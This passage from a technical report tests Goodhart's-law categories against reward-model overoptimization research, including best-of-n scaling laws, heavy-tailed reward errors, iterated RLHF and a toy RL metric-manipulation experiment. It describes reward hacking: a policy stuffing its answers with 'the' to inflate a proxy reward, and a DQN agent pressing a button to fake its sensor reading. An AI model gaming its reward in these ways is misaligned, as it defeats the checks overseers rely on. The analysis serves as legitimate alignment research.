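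In Smith and Winkler's simulations, too, disappointment was smaller when the options' true values were further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) issued a correction because an error in the simulation model had produced wrong numbers in one figure, but the pattern remained.

The idea predates *The Optimizer's Curse*, whose bibliography includes a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding in high-risk situations and a 1974 note by Brown on bias in revenue estimates for investment projects. Garrabrant didn't claim to have discovered it. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* he lists regression to the mean, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse as examples of regressional Goodhart. He also advises anyone who knows the exact relationship between proxy and goal to calculate the expected goal for a given proxy value, which is what the Gaussian identity does. The category can point a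 researcher to these formulas, but someone who had read only Smith and Winkler could have derived the same α.

The remedy is also older than the taxonomy. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's article and an overlapping one the blogger published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats the true values of the options as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average. In the Gaussian case with an average of zero, it multiplies every estimate by σ²/(σ² + τ²). If all the estimates are equally noisy, the same option still has the highest estimate, but its adjusted estimate is right on average, so the expected disappointment is zero.

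### What if the reward model is already calibrated?

If Bayesian shrinkage removes the disappointment, a good reward model might not show any. A reward model differs from a thermometer with random error because its best prediction is close to the average when it has little information about an answer's quality. An ideal predictor would return the posterior mean, which is the average gold reward given all the features of the answer it can detect.

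For such a reward model, the equation is reversed, and the gold reward equals the proxy plus a remainder that is unrelated to the proxy. The expected gold reward at proxy score u is then u, so the gap that Gao and colleagues read as regressional Goodhart is zero. The reward model may still be poor. If it can't detect most of what makes an answer good, it will score nearly every answer close to the average, and selecting by that score will raise the gold reward only slightly.

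This objection does not change the prediction for α. A posterior mean whose correlation with the gold reward is ρ has a standard deviation of ρσ, so the winner's expected proxy score and expected gold reward are both ρσm. The model with independent noise gives the same expected gold reward. If σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, α is about 0.78 in both cases, while the proxy slope is about 2.17 with independent noise and 0.78 for the posterior mean. The ratio of the gold slope to the proxy slope could then be anything from 0.36 to 1, depending on how much the reward model shrinks its scores to account for uncertainty.

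It would therefore be better to compare α with what a perfect proxy would achieve, about 1.3σ. The ratio is ρ in both cases. *Goodhart Taxonomy* has a version of the regressional effect that fits this comparison. When a proxy is only meant to correlate with the goal, Garrabrant compares typical members of the top few per cent by proxy with typical members of the top few per cent by goal. The first group has lower goal values, and calibration doesn't change that.

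Calibration matters for the 2022 results because Gao and colleagues recalibrated their proxies after the experiments. The training labels left out how strongly the gold model preferred an answer, so the reward models were poorly calibrated. The researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that best fit them to soft labels (preference probabilities that reflect the gold model's confidence) on a validation set.

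Under pure regressional Goodhart, this rescaling should roughly cancel the predicted gap. For small score differences, a preference probability is approximately ½ plus a quarter of the difference. Choosing the constant that best matches the probabilities is therefore nearly the same as fitting a line that predicts the gold differences from the proxy differences. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the best constant would be about ρ², so the recalibrated proxy and the gold reward should start out with about the same slope, however noisy the proxy was.

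With larger differences, the cancellation is only approximate. Gao and colleagues also don't state whether they computed the soft labels from the gold scores before or after scaling them to unit variance. So part of any remaining gap between the slopes may reflect the choice of scale. Rescaling a proxy can't change which answer scores highest, so the best-of-n gold curves, and therefore α, stay the same.

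In principle, Bayes' rule fully corrects for regressional Goodhart, but only if one has the right prior and can compute the posterior. A single constant fitted to ordinary answers is a much weaker correction. It makes the scores right on average for answers like those in the validation set, and that set may contain few answers like the winner of a best-of-60,000 draw.

### Noise with heavy tails

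The identity's conclusion that more optimization always helps depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve; financial returns are a standard example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) keeps the equation U = V + X and examines what happens with different tails.

They prove two results about selecting outcomes with U above a threshold t, both for noise that is independent of V. If the noise has sufficiently light tails and V has no upper bound, the expected V grows without limit as t rises. If the noise is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of V, the expected V returns to the average it would have without selection. The results differ because U is the sum of V and the noise. With light-tailed noise, a high V and a positive error usually both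 contribute to a very large U. With heavy-tailed noise, a very large U most probably comes from a single enormous error, which gives no information about V.

A synthetic experiment in the paper's appendix shows the difference in best-of-N sampling, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials. V had a standard deviation of 2 and came from a normal distribution or Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, except when it came from a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. With normal noise, V kept rising as N increased. With lognormal or Student's t noise, V rose and then began to fall at around N = 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. In the sixth, Kwa and colleagues report a peak near N = 100,000, although the range they describe ends at 65,536. With Lévy noise, V never rose much above zero.

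Whenever the noise variance is finite, the correlation between U and V in this experiment is 2/√5, or about 0.89. The formula ρσm therefore predicts the same V in all of these cases, about 5.8 at N = 1,000, even though V rises indefinitely with some kinds of noise and falls back with others. The regressional equation, with independent noise and no boundary or adversary, can thus produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues mainly attributed to another category.

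A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when the rewards are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These rewards are at least t, so they add about c to the average. The KL is roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of rewards above t. For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t increases. With light tails, limiting the KL also limits the average reward.

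Kwa and colleagues also produced the failure in a language model by using a reward model as the true goal and adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO and a KL target of 0.5. The model wrote reasonable text midway through training, but later it filled its answers with "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers built this error in by hand, and they note that capping the reward would have prevented the result.

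Kwa and colleagues examined whether two open reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by the chat version of Llama 2. The rewards were roughly normally distributed, with a longer tail on the low side. A short upper tail would also explain why the 2022 proxy curves bent slightly downwards. A smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave random strings of tokens scores that were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

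Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results don't resemble catastrophic failure, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward rather than the error, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

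These measurements don't explain the 2022 decline, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the goal. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

One of their footnotes contains an instructive example of such dependence. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every value of V. Yet very high proxy scores come almost entirely from answers with a mediocre V, because only those have errors large enough. By this report's calculation, the expected V rises to about 0.9 at a proxy score of 1.75 and falls to about 0.3 at a score of 4. (The footnote gives the limit at extreme scores as 0. It should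 be 1, because among the mediocre answers a higher V still makes a high score more likely, but the point that V stops growing stands.)

### Bounded goals and dependent errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out more combinations, mostly with independent errors. They look at the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative.

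With normal goal and noise, the law is weak and sets in extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the noise is exponential, the expected goal rises to a plateau, so further optimization neither helps nor hurts. Power-law noise, a common kind of heavy-tailed noise, is worse. In one plot, the expected goal rises, then drops sharply back to its level before any optimization, even though the overall correlation between measure and goal is above 0.99999.

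The negative correlation comes from a property of power laws. Noise that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. An option with a lower goal value needs more noise to be selected, so if it is selected, it tends to overshoot further and end up with a higher measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for this case, that the fraction of options kept should be at least √(ρ⁻² − 1). For a correlation of ρ = 0.9, that is about half the options, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker, and a thick enough tail on the goal makes the measure an excellent guide.

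In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's only simulation, which has no added noise, an algorithm recommends content to a user, and the measure underestimates how much past recommendations shift the user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The Gaussian formula predicts that the setting with the highest measure would score about 3.5 standard deviations above average on the goal. That setting actually scored 986, while the best available setting scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that so simple a model isn't compelling evidence about practice, but it does show how misleading a single correlation can be when the errors are systematic.

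Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, and if both are jointly normal, the expected goal above a high threshold t on the measure is about

t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With c = 0, this is the fraction from the 2022 identity. A calibrated reward model overrates bad answers and underrates good ones, so it corresponds to c = −b, which makes the fraction 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive fraction. The goal therefore keeps rising, even though its correlation with the measure among the selected options goes to zero. They call this outcome "benign."

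Their formula also narrows Kwa and colleagues' explanation of the 2022 decline. The fraction can be negative only if a + c is negative, so the proxy would have to be negatively correlated with the goal from the start. The gold reward would then fall without rising first. Dependence between the error and the goal can therefore explain a rise followed by a fall only if their joint distribution is not normal, as in the footnote example, where the size of the error changes with V.

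In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the goal is exponentially distributed and large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. As the threshold on the measure rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. Although heavier tails do more damage when errors are independent, here the expected goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter if the tail's shape parameter is 3, and to an eighth if it is 4, which gives a lighter tail.

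The example is purely theoretical, but it shows that measuring the tails of a reward model, as Kwa and colleagues did, is not enough to predict how optimization will affect the goal. The prediction also requires the gold rewards of answers with very high proxy scores, and for best-of-n sampling, collecting those rewards amounts to running the experiment whose result is being predicted.

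## Did the extremal category predict the fall in true reward, and the benefit of retraining?

Garrabrant described a goal whose value rises and then falls under best-of-n sampling, five years before Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured one. His example is precise enough to calculate with, but neither of the 2022 laws follows from it. Gao and colleagues stated the prediction about retraining in the taxonomy's terms, but they derived it from their reinforcement learning equation and two assumptions, one of which already contains half of the conclusion.

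### A bell curve with an edge

The example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* starts with a proxy U and a goal V that follow a correlated two-dimensional normal distribution. Garrabrant removes every point outside a ball around the centre, to represent a limit on what is feasible. He then draws k of the remaining points and keeps the one with the highest U, which is best-of-n sampling. As k increases, the winner at first improves on both U and V. With enough draws, however, the winner depends on the boundary rather than the correlation, because some point will land close to where U is as large as the ball allows and V is near zero.

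The post has no numbers. The ones below are this report's own calculation, for a correlation of 0.8, a radius of 3, and variances of 1 before the cut. Without the ball, V at a proxy value of u would be normal with a mean of 0.8u and a standard deviation of 0.6. The ball rules out any V above √(9 − u²), which lowers the average to

E[V | U = u] = 0.8u − 0.6·φ(b)/Φ(b), with b = (√(9 − u²) − 0.8u)/0.6.

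Here φ(b) is the height of the standard bell curve at b, and Φ(b) is the area to the left of b. (The ball also rules out very low values of V, but that matters only when u is almost 3.)

| Proxy value | Expected goal | Expected goal without the ball | Draws with a higher proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 in 7 |
| 2.1 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1 in 130 |
| 2.5 | 1.28 | 2.00 | 1 in 1,800 |
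| 2.8 | 0.85 | 2.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.40 | none |

The goal peaks at a proxy value of about 2.1, slightly before the trend line V = 0.8U reaches the boundary at 2.34. Comparing this with the scaling laws requires averaging over the winner's possible proxy values for each k. The last column below shows the best-of-n law, R = d(α − βd), with α and β chosen to match the example at k = 10 and k = 1,000.

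| k | d | Average goal of the winner | Best-of-n law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The example peaks higher than the law and falls more steeply. The reinforcement learning law through the same two points is further off, at about 1.2 for k = 60,000. In the long run, both laws fall below zero and keep falling without limit, while the goal in the ball only falls back to its average.

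The 2017 example predicts a hump but neither equation. Given the correlation and the radius, it determines where the hump is. The correlation can be estimated from ordinary samples, but the radius is harder to estimate because only about 3% of the uncut distribution lies outside the ball, and a modest sample would barely show that anything was missing. Yet the radius matters a lot. With a radius of 4, the best proxy value moves from 2.1 to about 2.9, and a draw that high turns up about once in a thousand instead of once in 130. A language model has no ball to measure, so someone would have to find out where very high proxy scores stop going together with good answers, which again means scoring those answers with the gold model.

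The extremal category did not predict whether true reward would collapse suddenly or decline gently, because it is compatible with both. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, later described a sharp change, "often with little or no warning", as the mark of extremal Goodhart and the reason it is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind. The 2022 curves bend smoothly, but that is only weak evidence against this description, because the ball has a perfectly sharp edge and still produces a smooth average. Points scatter around the trend line, so some of them hit the edge well before others.

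### Is β a measure of extremal Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be "mostly responsible" for the β term. In their account, the reward model was trained on answers from the initial policy, and the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens as optimization moves the policy away from such answers.

A weaker relation between the proxy and the gold reward doesn't by itself make the gold reward fall. If proxy scores above some level carried no information about quality, further optimization wouldn't change the gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' example, a reward model keeps rewarding length after length has stopped helping, so the gold reward levels off. The gold reward can fall only if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those that score a little lower, as happens near the edge of the ball.

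Best-of-n sampling also never changes the policy, so every winning answer is a sample from the initial policy and can be "out of distribution" only in the sense of being rare. Rare answers are still a serious problem for the reward model. By this report's arithmetic, 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 answers, of which about 180 would rank in the top thousandth for their prompts and about three in the top sixty-thousandth. A reward model that scores the winner of a best-of-60,000 draw was trained on almost no answers like it, so the extremal reading is at least plausible.

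Two of the measurements fit it as well. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant while β fell smoothly with reward model size, which they interpret as growing robustness. In the ball, a larger radius with an unchanged correlation would have a similar effect. (For best-of-n, however, both coefficients changed with size.)

The other measurement plots gold reward against proxy score instead of KL. Garrabrant defines the extremal category by how large the proxy U is, not by how far the policy has moved. If the category is right, gold reward should start to fall at a similar proxy score under different methods of optimization, even if they reach that score at very different KL distances. Gao and colleagues did find that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike on this plot. The match is imperfect, because reinforcement learning starts with a larger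 gap between the two scores and then reaches a higher peak. The match also isn't specific evidence for the extremal category, because gold reward depends mainly on proxy score in any model where an optimizer selects by that score alone.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that independent noise with heavy tails can also make further optimization harmful. Gao and colleagues reached the extremal explanation partly by elimination, but they had ruled out only well-behaved noise. We therefore can't tell what caused a fall in gold reward from the fall itself or from the size of β.

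One could instead test the remedies that Garrabrant recommends for extremal Goodhart, which are regularization and quantilization (picking at random from the top-scoring options instead of taking the best). The 2022 study includes one form of regularization, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold reward. It affected the gold reward only by halting the policy sooner, like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Halting sooner avoids the fall and agrees with Garrabrant's advice to choose a high proxy value but not one from a drastically different domain. However, a developer needs the fitted curve to know where to stop.

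### A proxy that leaves things out

Gao and colleagues also describe the extremal effect as a proxy that fails to depend on features that matter. They note that this resembles an earlier theoretical model with very similar curves, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In that model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine can raise those attributes only by taking resources from the others.

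In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, so the system maximizes those two.

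In an example constructed for this report, revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7. These values use up the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100) and give a utility of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1 when the proxy reaches its maximum and diversity and well-being reach zero.

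Utility follows the familiar pattern of rising and then falling, even though the proxy has no noise and measures its two attributes perfectly throughout. The curve bends because each further gain in revenue requires giving up more than the last. If the four attributes had started out balanced, utility would have fallen from the first step.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the eventual loss can be as large as one likes, whichever algorithm does the optimizing. The proof needs trade-offs that always become unfavourable if one pushes them far enough, and at least one omitted attribute that can sink very low. (The sum of squares in the example doesn't allow this, since lowering diversity below zero would free no resources.)

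Garrabrant's ball also limits a sum of squares, so the two examples have the same geometry, and one could call the recommendation system a case of extremal Goodhart with an economic explanation for the boundary. That explanation affects how much retraining would help. New comparisons of extreme answers should repair a reward model that fails because it has seen too few of them, but if the model fails because it can't represent diversity, they would help only as far as they change which attributes it rewards. Before any retraining, the gold reward could follow the same curve in both cases.

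### The retraining formula

The prediction that leogao stated in the taxonomy's terms is that iterated RLHF reduces extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. In iterated RLHF, developers optimize the policy for a while, collect new comparisons of its current answers, retrain the reward model, and continue optimizing.

To derive the prediction, start from the reinforcement learning law, R = d(α − β log d), and split the total distance d into k rounds of length d/k. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same in every round, and that distances add up across rounds. Each round then contributes

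(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)),

and k such rounds give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. This term contains β but not α, so Gao and colleagues infer that retraining doesn't affect whatever Goodhart effects α captures, such as the regressional one.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 and a total distance of 10, the gold reward is 4.2 after a single round, 7.7 with four rounds and 10 with ten. Because the reinforcement learning law has an infinite slope at zero, the formula predicts that splitting the same distance into more, shorter rounds would raise the gold reward without limit, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues note that the formula can hold only up to some maximum k, and they leave that maximum and the accuracy of both assumptions to further research.

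The first assumption, that α stays constant, means that a retrained reward model is no more accurate on ordinary answers than its predecessor. If α measures regressional Goodhart, then the claim that retraining leaves regressional Goodhart unchanged mostly restates this assumption. The assumption could easily be false, since a developer who keeps the old comparisons and adds new ones trains the new model on more data.

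The second assumption matters as much. Gao and colleagues base it on their observation that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so that d grew steadily. They observed this within single runs against one reward model. A retrained model might push the policy in a new direction. If successive directions were unrelated, it would be the squared distances that add, as in Pythagoras's theorem, and each of k rounds could cover d/√k. By this report's calculation, the total would then be

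R = √k·d(α − β log d + ½β log k),

where the α term grows with the number of rounds as well. The neat division, in which retraining helps with one Goodhart effect and not the other, would be gone.

The size of the benefit also comes from the equation, not the category. Applying the same steps to the best-of-n law changes the loss term from βd² to βd²/k, so ten rounds would remove nine tenths of the loss. "Retraining reduces extremal Goodhart" describes both results equally well. On the five-step scale, the taxonomy's statement gives a direction, while the formula gives a functional form and, with fitted coefficients, a number.

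Even the direction wasn't new. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers retrained reward models on fresh data, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had a theoretical argument for updating a proxy in short steps. Suppose the person always chooses as the proxy the attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resources, and the machine doesn't waste resources. Then any gain in the proxy is a real gain within some neighbourhood of the current state. If she updates the proxy before the machine leaves that neighbourhood, she can repeat such steps until the attributes in the proxy matter no more than the most important omitted one. In the recommendation example, this happens at the top of the hump, where all four attributes equal 5. The argument predicts steady improvement followed by a halt. It doesn't use Garrabrant's categories, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper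 mentions them among related work.

### Four rounds in AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a loop with a gold model in place of human labelers. They used AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and simulated feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They completed four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

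Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the initial policy. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in every configuration. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best.

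This agrees with the direction of the 2022 prediction, but it doesn't test the formula. The formula divides a fixed distance into k short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues made every round full length. Their best configuration also reset the policy to its starting point each time, so distances didn't accumulate. With constant α and β, every round would have traced the same curve, but the curves improved, so at least one coefficient must have changed. Nobody can tell which from the published results, because the paper doesn't fit α or β in the main text or the appendices. (The β in its equations is the strength of the KL penalty.) Fitting both coefficients in every round would show whether retraining lowers β and leaves α unchanged.

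The configuration closest to the formula, which carried the policy over from one round to the next, did worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after prolonged training. The result isn't strong evidence against the formula, because the experiment didn't stop each round early, as a fair test would have to. When a single round already runs far past its peak, chaining rounds adds up the losses.

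The study is more informative about the extremal category than about the formula. In one configuration, each new proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 instructions, so it had no more data than the first proxy, but its data came from an already optimized policy. This alone brought a large improvement over the first round, especially at high KL, where the first-round policy had collapsed. Since the amount of data hadn't increased, the change in where it came from can explain the improvement, as we'd expect if the first proxy had failed on outputs unlike its training data. The result comes from four seeds instead of eight.

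Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. The mismatch was small while the policy's answers resembled those in the current training data, and it grew again once the policy moved beyond them, most quickly in the first round. This is fairly direct support for the mechanism Gao and colleagues had in mind. However, the comparison could miss some errors, because the two distributions can look alike even when the proxy and gold models disagree about individual answers.

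The loop isn't guaranteed to converge. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relate it to performative prediction, the theory of models whose predictions influence the data they are later applied to. A reward model is stable in this sense if optimizing against it and then retraining yields the same model. Repeated retraining provably converges to such a model when, among other conditions, small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Reinforcement learning doesn't ensure this, since a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy. The plateau after three rounds may therefore be temporary.

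### More data, or data from elsewhere?

A newer scaling law gives an idea of how little one should expect from additional comparisons of the old kind. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gold reward from the number of comparisons M and the KL budget K. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and let p be the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain over the initial policy is then at most

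σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels give no information about any other answer. Even perfect use of the data can at most find the best of the relevant answers among those 2M, and the best of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M fitted the peak gold reward under best-of-n with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M. A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. √log M had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The results support the conclusion that returns diminish very quickly as M grows, but they are weaker evidence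 that the peak follows √log M rather than log M.

The theorem predicts quantitatively where the rise in gold reward has to end, without using an extreme region or an adversary. Optimization stops raising the gold reward because the information in the comparisons runs out. But the theorem only gives a ceiling, and doesn't explain why the gold reward should drop once optimization has gone too far.

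By this report's calculation, if p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 4,000 raises the ceiling by only about 9%. This figure relies on the proof's assumption that the comparisons were chosen without any information about the rewards. Retraining deliberately breaks this assumption, because an already optimized policy writes the new answers. The law therefore covers a single round, and Aouad and colleagues list an extension to adaptive preference collection as future work.

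## Was causal Goodhart ever measured separately?

No published experiment on a language model seems to have separated causal Goodhart from the other categories, although one small reinforcement learning experiment isolated it in 2020. *Goodhart Taxonomy* provides a test, since the effect should disappear when someone samples high proxy values instead of intervening to raise them. Other researchers have studied rewards that depend on the wrong features, mostly without using Garrabrant's term.

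Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he couldn't think of a good example of causal Goodhart in AI. He thought most AI systems didn't act in environments where it would be a problem, and that those that did could easily avoid it.

### Choosing a long answer or padding a short one

Suppose informative answers tend to be both better and longer, and padding is worthless. Let length and quality be jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. By this report's calculation, the longest of ten sampled answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations longer than a typical answer and 0.77 standard deviations better. Its length is a sign that it is informative, and choosing it doesn't change that relationship. Padding a typical answer to the same length doesn't improve it, and a gold model could detect the difference in quality between the two answers.

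Manheim and Garrabrant classify mistakes about causes in the same way. Someone who overlooks a shared cause and then only selects may get worse regressional effects or an extremal effect, "but not causal Goodhart effects."

Gao and colleagues use the term differently, describing causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart in which "selecting on the feature does not increase the gold score." But in their length example, informativeness causes both length and quality, so selecting longer answers does improve quality, as in the calculation above. Only the part of length unrelated to informativeness is useless, and under selection it acts like the noise X in U = V + X.

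Gao and colleagues are therefore right that the effect would resemble regressional Goodhart under best-of-n, but Manheim and Garrabrant wouldn't call that case causal. Perhaps the 2022 paper uses "select" loosely, for any kind of optimization. Even so, it expects causal Goodhart to behave like regressional Goodhart under both methods in the study. If the two effects always look alike, no gold reward curve can distinguish them, and the category loses the one difference that would have made it testable.

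### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The original definition suggests comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which the 2022 data partly allows. Best-of-n only selects among answers, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a policy to pad all its answers. If the reward model rewards length for its own sake, best-of-n should have the higher gold reward at equal proxy scores. This prediction would reach step three of the five-step scale.

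Gao and colleagues' chart of gold reward against proxy score is mixed evidence for the prediction. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap, as predicted, but it also reaches a higher peak, which contradicts the prediction. They made the chart for a different purpose, to see whether the proxy score measures the amount of optimization better than KL does.

One plausible way to rescue the prediction is to argue that reinforcement learning can produce good answers that the initial policy would almost never write, and that this benefit may outweigh the damage from padding. But unless the benefit is measured, either method could do better under this explanation, so there is no longer a prediction about which one will.

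### Is reinforcement learning on text an intervention?

The comparison also assumes that reinforcement learning intervenes on the text, which isn't obvious. The ideal policy under a KL penalty only reweights the initial policy's answers by their scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes it as

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ),

where π₀ is the initial policy, r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues mention a related view, that RLHF is a form of Bayesian inference starting from the initial policy. They offer it as a possible reason why their larger policy didn't overoptimize sooner.

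Reweighting alone can cause overoptimization. In an example from the 2026 paper, the initial policy gives two acceptable answers 49% of the time each and a bad one 2% of the time. The three answers have true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true value and 40% a spurious score, and the bad answer has the highest reward. This report's calculation uses spurious scores of 0, 0 and 1. The average true value is 0.74 at the start, rises to 0.82 at λ = 0.1, and falls to 0.47 at λ = 0.02. Best-of-100 sampling also gives about 0.47. The failure isn't causal Goodhart by Garrabrant's test, because sampling produces it too.

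Reweighting might even explain the larger early gap in the 2022 chart. Suppose the expected gold reward at proxy score u is au − bu², a curve that bends downwards. Averaged over answers whose scores have mean μ and variance v, the gold reward is aμ − b(μ² + v), so a wider spread of scores lowers it. If proxy scores are initially normal with variance 1, the ideal policy keeps that variance, while best-of-1,000 shrinks it to about 0.12. At the same average proxy score, the ideal policy's gold reward would be about 0.88b lower, even without any padding.

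But PPO was far from this ideal in the 2022 experiment, where it used much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Most of the PPO runs also had no KL penalty. PPO adjusts network weights that affect the answers to every prompt, so the model could well learn to pad its answers in general.

A sharper test would compare PPO's answers with the initial policy's answers to the same prompts at the same proxy scores. For a given prompt, both best-of-n and ideal reweighting change an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its proxy score, so they preserve the mix of padded and informative answers at each score. If PPO's answers had lower gold rewards, PPO must have changed that mix, for example by padding more of its answers. The test only works at scores that the initial policy sometimes reaches. The 2022 chart shows averages, so it can't replace this test.

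### A barometer with a button

The experiment that does isolate causal Goodhart is a toy problem that doesn't involve text. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) builds it around Manheim and Garrabrant's category. A dog wants to walk without a coat in the sun and with one in the rain. Its barometer reads the air pressure correctly 90% of the time, and the pressure predicts the next period's weather with 90% accuracy. The dog can accept a small penalty to wait for a better reading, or press a button that sets the reading to high. Pressing the button doesn't change the weather, so it is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation.

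Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each, with the true pressure hidden. A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, found the best strategy every time. It waited for a high reading and earned an average reward of 4.15. In all ten runs, DQN, which learns from a stored pool of past experience, pressed the button whenever the reading was low and earned only 2.05. When Ashton made the pressure visible, DQN found the best strategy every time.

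The problem is simple enough to check by hand. By this report's calculation, the chance of sun after a genuine high reading is 82%, and going out without a coat is worth 5.12 on average. After pressing the button, the chance of sun is 50%, and going out without a coat is worth nothing on average. Including the penalty for waiting, the two strategies should earn 4.12 and 2.06, very close to Ashton's results.

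Ashton's result is evidence against Garrabrant's remark that such errors are easily avoided, at least for DQN. The causal Goodhart category correctly implies that pressing the button won't help, but gives no indication of which algorithm would press it. A2C's success surprised Ashton, who suggested afterwards that DQN's stored experience mixes genuine high readings with readings the dog had caused.

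The experiment doesn't carry over directly to RLHF. Ashton's dog receives its true reward and mistakes a sign of good weather for a cause. A policy in RLHF receives the proxy as its reward, so manipulating the proxy does increase its reward. Like A2C, PPO learns from its current policy, but that doesn't protect it when the reward itself is wrong.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which searched for overoptimization in small simulated environments such as grids and random decision problems. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. They cite Ashton as well as Manheim and Garrabrant as related work, but they measure the size of the drop without breaking it down by Goodhart category. Their geometric explanation depends on the angle between the true reward and the proxy.

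### Robots that learn the wrong feature

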